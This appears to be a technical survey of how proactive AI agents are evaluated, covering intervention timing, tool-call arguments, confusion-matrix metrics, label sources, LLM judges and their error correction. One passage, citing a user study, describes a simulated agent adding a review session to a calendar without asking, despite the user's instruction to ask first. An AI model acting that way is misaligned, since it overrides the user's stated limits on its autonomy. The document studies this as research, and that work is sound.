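# Evaluating proactive AI agents: measuring when they step in, which tools they call and with what arguments

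## What a proactive agent decides, and how a test of it is built

A proactive agent is an AI system that can start helping without an explicit request. Most assistants built on large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) are reactive, meaning they carry out instructions a person gives them. A proactive agent reads a stream of events, such as incoming messages, calendar entries or video from smart glasses, and decides whether to offer help. A system that speaks first is proactive only if it chose to do so. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), for example, excludes a timer that a user sets in advance, because the user's rule fixes when it goes off. Evaluating a proactive agent means scoring its choices, and a single act of help involves several.

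### From a missed bus to a tool call

*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces its agent with the example of a user who reaches a bus stop just after the bus has left and has not asked the agent for anything. The agent works from the video and sound that smart glasses and earphones capture, from phone notifications, and from notes on the user's habits and preferences.

The agent must first judge whether the user needs help. A commuter who knows that another bus comes in four minutes doesn't, but one with a train to catch probably does. In Yang and colleagues' system, a model rates the need for help from 1 (none) to 5, and the agent steps in only if the rating reaches a threshold, which they set at 3.

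The agent also has to decide when to step in. Timetable information helps while the person is standing at the stop and working out what to do. It is too early while they are still in a meeting across town, and too late once they have hailed a taxi. The span of time in which an intervention helps is its useful window.

An agent that steps in will often need tools, which are outside programs such as a map, a calendar or a messaging app. ContextAgentBench, the system's accompanying benchmark, has twenty. At the bus stop, the agent can check the GPS position and the time, look up the bus schedule and use a ride-booking app. Each step is a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and its arguments, which are the values the program needs to run. Two calls for this case might look like this:

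```
{"tool": "CheckBusSchedule",
 "arguments": {"bus_stop": "University"}}

{"tool": "BookUber",
 "arguments": {"start": "University", "destination": "Central Station"}}
```

Both tools come from the benchmark. The first takes the name of a stop, and the second takes a starting point and a destination. The labels and places in the example are only illustrative. If the agent swaps the two places in the second call, it has picked the right tool but sends the car to the wrong place, an error that a score based only on tool names would miss.

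The agent also has to decide how far to go. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which human experts judge the agents' responses, sorts actions into four levels. At L0 (observation), the agent only looks or retrieves information. At L1 (attention), it points something out to the user. At L2 (preparation), it prepares an action without making any external commitment for the user. At L3 (execution), it changes the user's commitments or has effects in the world. At the bus stop, L1 would be telling the user that the next bus is 25 minutes away, L2 filling in a ride request for the user to approve, and L3 ordering the ride. Higher levels are not inherently better. In the paper's example of a calendar entry for a trip, discovering that supplies are missing may justify a reminder without permitting a purchase.

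People seem to care whether an agent follows their wishes about how much it should do on its own, separately from whether its work is right. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 30 participants saw scenarios and simulated interaction logs. In one log, the user of a language-class app tells the agent always to ask before adding a review session to the calendar. On the fourth day, the agent adds one in a free slot without asking. When the quality of the work was equal, participants chose the agent that followed the user's wishes in 88.3% of comparisons.

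A mistake early in this sequence can hide how well the agent would have handled the later steps. If an agent wrongly stays silent at the bus stop, the test can't show whether it would have called the right tools. An agent that speaks up needlessly may still call its tools flawlessly. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the content of help twice, once when the agent is told the correct moment to step in and once when it chooses its own moments.

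### What changes when nobody asks

A test of an ordinary assistant starts from a question or an instruction, which tells the system when to respond and what about. Skill at answering such prompts carries over poorly to acting without them. In *Omni-Life (2026)*, a benchmark for assistants that follow daily life on video, Google's Gemini reached 78.25% accuracy on content when it answered direct questions. When it had to follow the stream and speak up unprompted, its recall was 3.42%, meaning it made about one in thirty of the required interventions.

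Part of the difficulty is that the right response is usually silence. Tang and colleagues describe open streams in which most moments give the agent no reason to help. *MemoProAgent (2026)*, which deals with assistants that draw on a long memory of the user's past, requires exactly one correct intervention inside each window and silence everywhere else, so repeating a correct alert counts as an error. Oh and colleagues add cases in which an opportunity has lapsed or someone has already dealt with the problem. In these cases, the agent should notice the opportunity but not act on it.

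There may also be more than one good answer. A user at a bus stop could welcome both the time of the next bus and the price of a ride, and neither has to arrive at an exact second. A test that stored a single action at a single instant would mark good help as wrong. Tang and colleagues allow for differences in timing by giving each event an interval of valid times. Pei and colleagues had annotators judge each response on its merits, so two different responses to the same situation can both pass. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas (2026)* argues that a correct response or a completed task is not enough for success, because the help must also suit the moment and respect the user's context, autonomy and preferences.

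*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the design problem to 1990s research on user interfaces, particularly Eric Horvitz's principle that a system should weigh its confidence against the consequences of being wrong before it intervenes. Testing of proactive LLM-based agents began with *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Its benchmark, ProactiveBench, gives a model descriptions of computer activity. The model proposes a task in words or proposes nothing, and a second model, trained on human verdicts, accepts or rejects the result. ContextAgentBench added tool names and arguments in 2025. By 2026, benchmarks also covered timing and scope. In *ProEvent* (2026), agents keep a user's timetable current from ongoing chats and are scored on whether their actions are timely and correct. HALO records whether help went too far or not far enough.

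### The parts of a test

Despite these differences, the tests have much the same parts. The agent sees an event stream and is scored at decision points, where it either acts or stays silent. Each decision point has a reference label for what the agent should have done. A log records what it did, and a scoring rule computes scores from the label and the log.

An excerpt from the data of Lu and colleagues shows how closely spaced an agent's decisions can be. Within about seven seconds, a user opened a new browser tab, switched to a code editor, and stayed there without doing anything. Each event has a timestamp and is a point at which the agent must decide whether to step in. The agent offered personalised search recommendations at the first, a new terminal window at the second, and general help with coding at the third, and all three proposals were rejected.

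A test's designers choose how to set its decision points. Tang and colleagues list fixed slices of time, changes in the event stream, stages of a task, and windows that users would find acceptable, and they want every study to state which it used. *APM-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark for video assistants, uses time intervals. At the end of each interval, the model receives a prompt about whether useful and timely help was called for during that interval, and must return either SILENT or INTERVENE, with a reason. The choice of decision points affects how many correct silences an agent earns. An agent that stays quiet through an uneventful hour earns 60 if the test divides the hour into 60 decision points, but 12 if it divides the hour into 12.

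The selection of moments matters even more than their spacing. Tang and colleagues insist on a complete stream, fixed in advance, rather than a collection of cases in which the system should help. They point to PROBE, a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic workplace scenarios, each containing a problem for the agent to find. Such a test can measure whether an agent finds the problem and picks a sensible plan, but not whether it holds back when no help is needed. Other tests include negative cases, where the agent should not step in, but not in the proportions found in ordinary life. The voice-agent benchmark in *From Reactive to Proactive (2026)* balances its 1,182 samples between positive and negative cases. Several of the scores below depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of decision points at which the user needs help.

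The log should hold more than the agent's final output. In the minimal record that Tang and colleagues propose, each entry gives:

- the user, the session and the time, with the observations then visible to the agent;
- any occasion for help and the interval in which help would be valid;
- the actions open to the agent, what it had authority to do, and the risk;
- the action it chose and its confidence in it;
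- whether the user saw, accepted, rejected or undid the action, and how things turned out;
- who or what supplied the label.

If a benchmark records only whether the agent intervened or stayed silent, researchers can compute the basic counts but can't tell whether the agent acted too early or without permission.

### Replay and simulation

A tester can run the event stream in two ways. In a replay, the events are fixed beforehand and the agent's actions don't change them. HALO uses this method. For each decision point, the test software resets the user's apps and files to their starting state, plays the events up to that point, and takes one response from the agent. Earlier interventions don't carry over, so all agents face the same situations and can be compared directly. The drawback is that if an agent gives the same reminder at five decision points in a row, the test treats the user as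 never having heard it before.

In a simulation, a program plays the user and reacts to the agent. In the environment that Nathani and colleagues built, a simulated user moves through phone apps screen by screen while the agent observes. The agent may propose a plan, which it carries out only if the user accepts. Replay is a sound way to check whether an agent recognises a need in a given situation, but it can't show what happens next, such as whether the bus-stop message saved the user ten minutes or whether a third interruption led them to switch the agent off. Simulation can show this, but Tang and colleagues caution that its results hold only within its model of the user. Nathani and colleagues make the stronger claim that faithful evaluation is possible only through interaction, because what users do depends on what the assistant does.

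### Counting right and wrong decisions

If a test records only whether the agent acted and whether the user needed help, each decision point has one of four outcomes. Statisticians call the table of these outcomes a confusion matrix.

| | User needs help | User does not need help |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent intervenes** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), a false alarm |
| **Agent stays silent** | False negative (FN), a missed opportunity | True negative (TN), a warranted silence |

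Four standard scores follow from the counts.

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). Of the times the agent stepped in, the share at which it was right to.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). Of the times the user needed help, the share at which the agent stepped in.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). The share of all decision points that the agent got right, silences included.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are.

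Suppose a day contains 200 decision points and the user needs help at 20 of them, a base rate of 10%. The agent intervenes 30 times, 15 of them at points where the user needs help. That gives 15 true positives, 15 false positives, 5 false negatives and 165 true negatives. Precision is 15/30, or 50%. Recall is 15/20, or 75%. F1 is 30/50, or 60%, and accuracy is 180/200, or 90%.

An agent that never does anything would also have an accuracy of 90%, because it gets all 180 quiet moments right and all 20 needs wrong. Tang and colleagues warn that constant silence earns a high accuracy where needs are rare. The silent agent's failure is clear from its recall and F1, which are both 0%. Its precision is undefined because it made no interventions.

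Benchmarks fill the four boxes differently. Lu and colleagues count a true positive when the user accepts the task the agent proposes, and a false positive when the user rejects it. A user may reject a task because they needed nothing, or because they needed something else, like the person at the bus stop who wants the timetable and is offered a taxi. Suppose 5 of the 15 well-placed interventions in the example were of the second kind. Under the rule of Lu and colleagues, they move from TP to FP, which leaves TP = 10, FP = 20 and FN = 5. Precision drops to 33%. Recall becomes 10/15, or 67%, although the agent met only 10 of the user's 20 needs, because the five wrong offers count neither as successes nor as missed opportunities.

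## Who decides that help was needed: labels and judges

Every score described so far is calculated against reference labels, so mistakes in the labels make the score wrong. In the earlier example, a day has 200 decision points and 20 needs. If an agent steps in at exactly those 20 but the labeller overlooks 5 of them, 5 correct interventions count as false alarms. Precision drops to 75% and F1 to 86%, although the agent made no mistakes. Label errors can also raise a score. An agent that misses the same 5 needs and steps in only at the other 15 gets a perfect F1, because its missed opportunities count as correct silences.

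Benchmark designers get their labels from annotators, from models that stand in for annotators, or from records of what users did. None of these directly shows what the user wanted at the time.

### Annotators, and a model trained on their verdicts

An annotator reading a log of someone else's computer activity can see what the person did but has to guess what they wanted. Lu and colleagues made the guess easier by asking about concrete offers. For each event, nine language models proposed tasks, and the researchers kept the five proposals that were most similar in meaning. Three annotators marked each proposal "accept", "reject" or "reject all", the last meaning that the events implied no task the user might want done. The researchers used the majority vote and labeled an event as a need if at least one proposal was accepted. They could therefore miss a need that none of the five proposals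 addressed.

This work produced 1,760 entries. Each new agent makes new proposals, and hiring annotators to judge them is slow, so Lu and colleagues trained a reward model to imitate the annotators' verdicts. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 1,640 of the entries. It takes the recent events and the agent's proposal, or a note that there was none, and outputs "accepted" or "rejected". On the remaining 120 entries, it reached an F1 of 91.80% and an accuracy of 91.67% against the human majority. The paper gives the same 91.67% for agreement among the annotators themselves, so there is little room to improve on this test.

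Lu and colleagues also used general models without the extra training as judges. The table shows how often the reward model and OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the human majority in each kind of case.

| Case | Reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Help needed, agent makes an offer the user accepts | 100% | 100% |
| No help needed, agent makes an offer | 100% | 0% |
| No help needed, agent stays silent | 86.67% | 100% |
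| Help needed, agent stays silent | 80% | 3.33% |

The percentages fit 30 entries per case, which would mean that GPT-4o accepted 119 of the 120 responses. Its F1 as a judge was still 67.04%, close to the 66.67% it would have got by accepting every response. Lu and colleagues found that general models could not infer what the user might need and tended to accept any help, however vague.

Such a judge would reward an agent that offers help at every opportunity. Suppose an agent makes an offer at all 200 decision points of the example day. It meets the 20 needs but raises 180 false alarms, so its true F1 is 18%. GPT-4o, judging as it did in the test, would accept all 200 offers and give the agent 100%. An agent that made offers only at the 20 needs could not score higher and might score slightly lower, because the only response GPT-4o rejected in the test was a silence.

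The reward model's faults are milder. It accepted 6 of the 30 silences that people counted as missed opportunities, and each such error raises an agent's recall. The paper's four cases also leave out wrong offers to users who do need help, so the reward model's accuracy on those is unknown.

### A panel of LLM judges

In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that weighs the likely harm of a false alarm before it speaks. They used the ProactiveBench events but replaced the reward model with a majority vote of three LLMs (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on whether the user needed help and would probably accept it. Seven volunteers labelled 229 events as a check, and the LLMs' majority matched theirs on 89.1% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.71).

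Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if two raters answered at random while keeping their own overall shares of "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 62%, and the panel's observed agreement was 71% of the way from there to 100%.

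Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer dominates. Two raters who each say "no need" at a random 90% of decision points agree 82% of the time. In *STALE* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents notice that their memories are out of date, the LLM judge agreed with people on 95.83% of all the responses checked, with a kappa of 0.92. On GPT-5.4's responses alone, agreement was almost the same at 95.00%, but kappa was 0.84, partly because the labels were more lopsided.

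A kappa of 0.71 is respectable, and it shows that the panel as a whole was far more discerning than GPT-4o had been in 2024. But GPT-4o is still one of the three voters, and if it still accepted nearly everything, one vote from either of the other two would usually be enough for a majority.

Adding LLM judges to a panel helps less than adding independent judges would, because LLMs tend to be wrong about the same items. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine LLMs, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.206 among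 ten judges, equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and neither a different model family nor a different prompt style removed the shared errors. At those correlations, a panel of three is equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent judges.

Using DeepSeek-R1 as a judge creates a further risk of bias, because it was also the teacher model whose outputs Fu and colleagues used to train their agent. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favour models trained on the judges' own output. The bias averaged 23.6% when the same model generated the training data and did the judging, 8.9% when the two models came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. In the PRISM paper, the trained agent still scored 3.13 F1 points above its teacher when judged by a second panel without DeepSeek-R1, and 2.80 points above it when judged by humans. These results suggest that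 the agent's lead over its teacher is real, but since DeepSeek-R1 could favour both models, they don't settle whether it inflated the agent's lead over unrelated ones.

### Old scores beside new ones

The PRISM paper's main results table gives its agent an F1 of 86.61% and the best agent from 2024, Qwen2-7B-Proactive, 66.47%. The difference of 20.14 points is the improvement that the abstract announces. Both scores stand under one heading for results judged by LLMs, but five of the baseline rows, with five figures each, match the table that Lu and colleagues published in 2024 to the second decimal. Those figures came from the reward model. A new panel would hardly reproduce 25 of them exactly, so Fu and colleagues almost certainly carried the rows over. Sorted by judge, the F1 scores look like this:

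| Agent | Reward model (2024) | LLM panel (2026) | People (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.60% | – | – |
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive | 66.47% | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B, before PRISM training | – | 73.34% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 83.28% | 82.05% |
| Qwen3-8B-PRISM | – | 86.61% | 84.85% |

No agent appears under both the old judge and the new one, so the 20-point gap mixes the effects of changing the agent and changing the judge. Changing the judge could produce a gap that large by itself. An agent that offers help at every decision point has a recall of 100%. If a judge accepts half of its offers, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67%. If a more lenient judge accepts three quarters of the same offers, its F1 is 86%. Qwen2-7B-Proactive is close to the first case, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.78%.

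This doesn't prove that the new panel is more lenient. The data support the gains measured under one judge, which are about 13 points over the untrained Qwen3-8B and 3 over DeepSeek-R1. Measuring the lead over the 2024 agents would require scoring their responses with the new panel, or PRISM's with the reward model. Anyone doing this would first need to establish which panel was used, because an appendix reports the same two scores, 83.28% and 86.61%, for a panel of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2 and Llama-3-70B.

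### Correcting for a judge's errors

Research on LLM judges of agents grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, and much of it warns against mistaking consistency for accuracy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared LLM judges with the built-in scoring of tau2-bench, a test of agents in customer-service tasks. The judges agreed with themselves 98.2% of the time and with the built-in scoring 56.2% of the time. Rule-based scoring is not always more accurate, however. For AgentRewardBench, which the paper also describes, experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents and found that rule-based scoring reported too few successes. Judges also tend to overlook missteps when the outcome is good. In work by Mohammadi (2026) that the paper cites, they caught 45% of the defects in runs that ended with a correct answer. For a proactive agent, such a defect could be an unauthorised purchase made while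 planning a trip that otherwise turns out well.

*ProactBench* (2026), a different benchmark from ProactiveBench, grades unrequested help as pass, partial or fail. On 45 items where the human raters had reached a consensus, a GPT-5.4 judge gave the same grade on 29, was one grade off on 13, and gave the opposite grade (pass for fail or fail for pass) on 3. It was more lenient than the raters in 11 of the 16 disagreements.

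If a tester knows how often a judge errs, arithmetic can undo part of the damage. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between an agent's true share of good responses, θ, and the share p that the judge accepts:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good responses it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad responses it rejects. In the 120-entry test, the reward model accepted 56 of the 60 responses that people approved and rejected 54 of the 60 that they didn't, so q₁ is 93.3% and q₀ is 90%. With this judge, an agent that is always right would score 93.3%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 76.7%. GPT-4o's specificity was 1 in 60, so an agent that is always wrong would score 98.3% with GPT-4o as the judge.

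Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the reward model, a measured 76.7% becomes (0.767 − 0.1) / 0.833, or 80% again. The denominator is the judge's Youden index. For GPT-4o it is 0.017, and dividing by that multiplies any sampling error by about 60, too much for the correction to be useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ on a set of responses that people have also labelled, and reporting confidence intervals that account for the limited size of both that set and the test set. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for commercial transaction agents, argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, not just list it alongside.

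The correction can rank agents wrongly, because a judge may err at different rates on different agents. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's Youden index was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and a correction shared between the models ranked the better one below the worse with high confidence. This problem can easily arise with proactive agents, because a judge may be lenient on offers and strict on silences, and agents differ greatly in how often they speak. Each agent's responses therefore need their own human-checked sample.

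### Labels made with hindsight

Some needs become clear only later in a conversation, so *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight to label each turn. An LLM annotated customer-service and mortgage conversations for actions that software could take unasked, such as pulling up a caller's account. For each turn, it read the full transcript, including later turns, and marked which actions would help, which of the required details were known, and whether each action was ready to run. The paper calls these labels "reference actions" rather than ground truth because acting earlier might have been just as good.

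They then annotated 10,042 customer-service dialogues again, using an annotator that saw only the dialogue up to each point, and compared both sets of labels with what the human service agent had done.

| | Sees the whole dialogue | Sees only the past |
|---|---|---|
| Human agent's actions that had a label ready in time | 87.14% | 78.61% |
| Labelled actions that the human agent never took | 47.18% | 58.10% |
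| Account look-ups that the annotator missed | 1.3% | 45.5% |
| Dialogues whose labels were good enough to use | 70.3% | 58.1% |

Hindsight scores better on every line, but the comparison is unfair because the labels are judged against what the human agent did, which the annotator with hindsight could read in the transcript. The second line is also doubtful because an action that the human agent never took may still have been a good idea. Ding and colleagues themselves say that the recorded actions are only some of the valid opportunities. Hindsight also did not yield many early labels. When a label had to be ready at least one turn before the human agent acted, the 87.14% fell to 42.71%. For a large share of actions, the annotator therefore marked the action as "ready" at the same turn that the human agent was already taking it.

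The main objection to labeling with hindsight is that it can penalize an agent for missing what it could not have known. Suppose ten commuters look exactly alike to the agent, and one of them has a train to catch. An annotator with hindsight marks that one as needing help and the other nine as not needing it. If the agent treats all ten the same, it must either fail to help the one or disturb the nine. Either choice lowers its score, even if it was the best one available. Hindsight labels show whether help would have been useful, but not whether stepping in was right on the evidence. To judge that, the annotator has to see only what the agent saw. In HALO, Pei and colleagues did this by giving annotators only the events up to the decision point. The two methods can also be used in sequence, with one annotator using hindsight to find the needs and another, without it, checking whether the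 signs were already there.

### What users themselves did

Records of user behaviour avoid the guessing but cover only part of the day. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students, and took each moment when a user turned to a chatbot as a sign of need. A vision model found 7,222 such moments among 28,528 events, a base rate of 25.3%. These are real needs, but only those that the user noticed and thought a chatbot could meet, so they exclude cases such as a user who doesn't know that the last bus has gone. A question to a chatbot also doesn't prove that the user would have welcomed an interruption a minute earlier.

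The recordings can also be used to check labels from simulated users. Real requests for help were much more clustered in time than those of an LLM that decided at the same candidate moments whether to ask. On a burstiness scale from −1 (perfectly regular) to 1 (extremely clustered), the real requests scored 0.787 and the LLM's scored 0.166.

Whether people accept an actual offer is closer still to what a tester wants to know. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant offered unrequested suggestions about code quality. The programmers could engage with, dismiss or ignore each of its 229 interventions. They engaged with 52% of those made just after they committed a finished change, and dismissed 62% of those made after they turned down an AI edit. Logs like these can be used to estimate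 precision but not recall, because nobody reacts to an offer that the assistant never made. A dismissal is also ambiguous, since the suggestion may have been bad or badly timed.

Allowing a third answer besides yes and no removes some of that ambiguity. In Nathani and colleagues' study, simulated users can accept a proposal, reject it, or first gather more context, for instance by opening an email whose notification prompted the agent to propose a meeting. With Claude as the assistant, they accepted 72.1% of proposals and rejected 7.8%. With Google's Gemma, they accepted only 16.0% outright, mostly because the offers came before the user had the information to judge them, which a count of acceptances alone would not show.

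### When people disagree

People mostly agree on whether an agent finished a task, but agree less on whether it should have acted and least on exactly when. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators judged 931 runs by phone-operating agents as success or failure. *DelegationBench* (2026) had three annotators decide whether an agent should go ahead or hold back in 156 scenarios. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) gave three annotators the same written rubric and asked where they would interrupt a coding agent in a 56-action run. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators sorted 120 interventions by type.

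| Source | Question | Agreement between pairs | Kappa between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Did the agent succeed? | 88.4% on average | – |
| *DelegationBench* | Act or hold back? | 74% to 80% | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| Modgil | Interrupt at this action? | 63% to 86% | −0.18 to 0.35 |
| *Why2Speak* | What kind of intervention is it? | – | 0.23 |

Modgil's three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action received a flag from all three. The two who agreed most gave the same verdict on 86% of the actions, but mainly because both left most actions unflagged, so their kappa was only 0.35. These figures come from one run by one agent, so the exact values mean little. LLM judges did no better. GPT-5.4-mini never called for an interruption, and Claude flagged 6 actions for one type of intervention in one run and 13 in a second run with identical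 settings.

Disagreement of this kind limits the score any agent can reach. Suppose that 7 out of 10 people waiting at the bus stop would welcome an alert, 3 would not, and nothing in the agent's data tells them apart. If each label comes from one person, the best policy is to alert everyone, which is right 70% of the time. If half of a benchmark's situations divide people 90 to 10 and the other half 60 to 40, the ceiling on accuracy is the average of 90% and 60%, or 75%. A score of 73% may look mediocre, but it is then close to the best possible. A score well above the ceiling suggests that the agent has learned the habits of particular annotators.

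Labelling by majority vote raises the highest score an agent can reach, but people still disagree about whether the alert was needed. With three annotators drawn at random from the people at the bus stop, the majority favours the alert 78.4% of the time. With hundreds of annotators, the majority nearly always favours it, so an agent that alerts everyone scores close to 100% while still bothering 3 people in 10.

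Whether to use the majority label depends on why annotators disagree. If the question has a factual answer, such as whether two appointments overlap, a dissenting annotator has probably made a mistake, and the majority corrects it. If annotators want different things, the benchmark should keep the split. For example, if seven of ten want an alert at the bus stop, the alert scores 0.7 and silence 0.3, and an agent that estimates a 70% chance that the alert is welcome gets credit for a good estimate. The split matters most when it is close or when the minority has a lot to lose, as with a payment. If the agent has notes on each user's preferences, a label for each user is better, because the agent may be able to tell which users want the alert.

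A single annotator can also find more than one response acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, where the rater marks every answer they find reasonable. Under forced choice, an annotator who finds an alert and silence equally reasonable has to pick one at random, so the agent is marked wrong half the time for a response the annotator found acceptable.

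## Scoring whether the agent should have stepped in

Once every decision point has a reference label, a tester can count how often the agent was right to act or to stay silent. Most benchmarks report similar-sounding figures but calculate them differently, and papers sometimes use one name for two quantities. The differences are easy to see in a single log with 200 decision points, where the user needs help at 40 of them.

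| | Help needed (40) | No help needed (160) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent intervenes** | 30 true positives | 20 false alarms |
| **Agent stays silent** | 10 missed opportunities | 140 warranted silences |

The agent intervenes 50 times and is right 30 times, so its precision is 60%. It meets 30 of the 40 needs, a recall of 75%. F1 is 60/90, or 66.7%, and accuracy is 170/200, or 85%.

An agent that never intervened would have an accuracy of 80% on this log, only 5 points lower than the agent being scored. Each true positive (TP) adds one correct decision compared with never intervening, and each false positive (FP) removes one, so the gain in accuracy is (TP − FP)/200, here 10/200. An agent with a precision below 50% is therefore less accurate than one that never intervenes, however many needs it meets.

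### What a false alarm rate is a share of

The log contains 20 false alarms, and the literature turns such a count into a rate in three ways:

- As a share of the 50 interventions, it is 40%. This is one minus precision, which statisticians call the false discovery rate.
- As a share of the 160 points where no help was needed, it is 12.5%. Statisticians call this the false positive rate.
- As a share of all 200 points, it is 10%.

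The miss rate also depends on the denominator. The 10 missed opportunities are 25% of the needs (one minus recall) but 5% of all decision points.

For a user wondering whether the agent's next message is worth reading, the relevant figure is the 40% of interventions that are false alarms. The false-alarm rate at points that need no help, 12.5%, measures how well the agent holds back when it should. False alarms as a share of all points, 10%, depend on both that rate and the base rate, because 10% is 12.5% times the 80% of points that need no help. If the tester adds 200 uneventful points at which the agent correctly says nothing, the user gets the same messages and false alarms are still 40% of interventions, but they drop to 5.6% of no-need points and 5% of all points. Misses halve to 2.5% of all points, and accuracy rises to 92.5%.

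Dividing by time avoids this dependence on how finely the test slices the day. If the log covers ten hours, the agent raises two false alarms an hour. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), which tests assistants on streaming video, counts unmatched responses per minute. Its own system produced 0.04 a minute in one condition, or one every 25 minutes, with an F1 of 42.43%. Dispider, an older system, produced even fewer, but mainly because it hardly ever helped, with an F1 of 1.09%.

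The names of these rates don't reliably indicate their denominators. *ProEvent* abbreviates its False Detection Rate to FDR, the usual abbreviation for the false discovery rate, but divides by the time steps that needed no action. *ProMemAgent* (2026), on assistants that help users follow up on things they meant to do later, computes its false detection rate (FD) over the cases where the agent should stay silent. ContextAgentBench also reports an FD, but as a share of all samples.

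The results table in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has two columns headed "False-Alarm" that use different denominators. The paper tests Pro-Memory, a system that keeps a list of pending intentions and checks whether each is due. On PM-Bench, which simulates seven days in 80 decision steps, the rate is the number of false-alarm actions divided by the number of steps. On ProactiveBench, it is one minus precision. Pro-Memory's rates with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, 10.0% on PM-Bench and 39.2% on ProactiveBench, therefore can't be compared.

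| Rate | On the log | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms / interventions | 40% | Lu and colleagues; Fu and colleagues; Bei and colleagues on ProactiveBench |
| False alarms / points without a need | 12.5% | *ProEvent*; *ProMemAgent* |
| False alarms / all points | 10% | Yang and colleagues; Bei and colleagues on PM-Bench, counting actions |
| Misses / points with a need | 25% | *ProEvent*; Bei and colleagues on ProactiveBench |
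| Misses / all points | 5% | Yang and colleagues |

The choice can reverse a comparison. ProactiveBench has 233 test events, and the rates that Bei and colleagues publish are precise enough to work back to the counts. These are the counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any memory system and with Pro-Memory:

| | No memory | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted offers (TP) | 8 | 104 |
| Rejected offers (FP) | 16 | 67 |
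| Rejected silences (FN) | 61 | 7 |
| Accepted silences (TN) | 148 | 55 |
| FP / all offers | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| FP / (FP + TN) | 9.8% | 54.9% |
| FP / all events | 6.9% | 28.8% |

Pro-Memory cuts false alarms by more than a third on the published measure but raises them at least fourfold on either of the other two. The results differ because Pro-Memory made 171 offers instead of 24. A larger share of them were good, but the user would still have had to turn down 51 more offers. On PM-Bench, where the denominator is fixed, the number of false alarms fell from 18 to 8.

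Another problem with ProactiveBench is that recall has a different denominator for each agent, because rejected offers don't count as needs. In the same counts, TP and FN add up to 69 needs for one agent and 111 for the other, although both saw the same 233 events.

### Rating need from 1 to 5

ContextAgentBench fixes its labels in advance. It has 1,000 samples from nine everyday scenarios, ranging from work to casual conversation, and uses the twenty tools described earlier. Each sample describes a single moment in text, covering what the user sees and hears, any phone notifications, and sometimes who the user is and what they like. The label includes a need score on the five-point scale and, if the score is at least 3, the tools the agent should call. The agent predicts its own need score, and the same threshold applies.

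Yang and colleagues had annotators write 200 samples based on situations from their daily lives and review one another's work, partly to catch labels that called for too much help. Language models then generated more samples modelled on these, and annotators and a script checked the new ones. A smaller version of the dataset, with 300 samples, pairs the text with real video and audio.

The benchmark has four metrics for predicting need: accuracy, missed detections, false detections and the root mean square error (RMSE) of the need scores. The paper gives no formulas for the two detection rates, but they must be shares of all samples, as accuracy is. Every sample is either a correct decision, a miss or a false alarm, and the three figures add up to about 1 in every row of the results. For ContextAgent built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, for example, accuracy is 0.874, missed detections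 are 0.030 and false detections are 0.095, for a total of 0.999.

ContextAgent's false detection rate of 9.5% therefore understates how often it steps in when it should stay silent. The other results limit how many samples needed no help. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a prompt adapted from Lu and colleagues, had false detections on 31.6% of samples, so at least that many needed none. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1-7B missed a need on 41.1%, so at most 58.9% needed none. ContextAgent therefore stepped in on between 16% and 30% of the samples that needed no help. By the same reasoning, it missed 4% to 7% of the needs.

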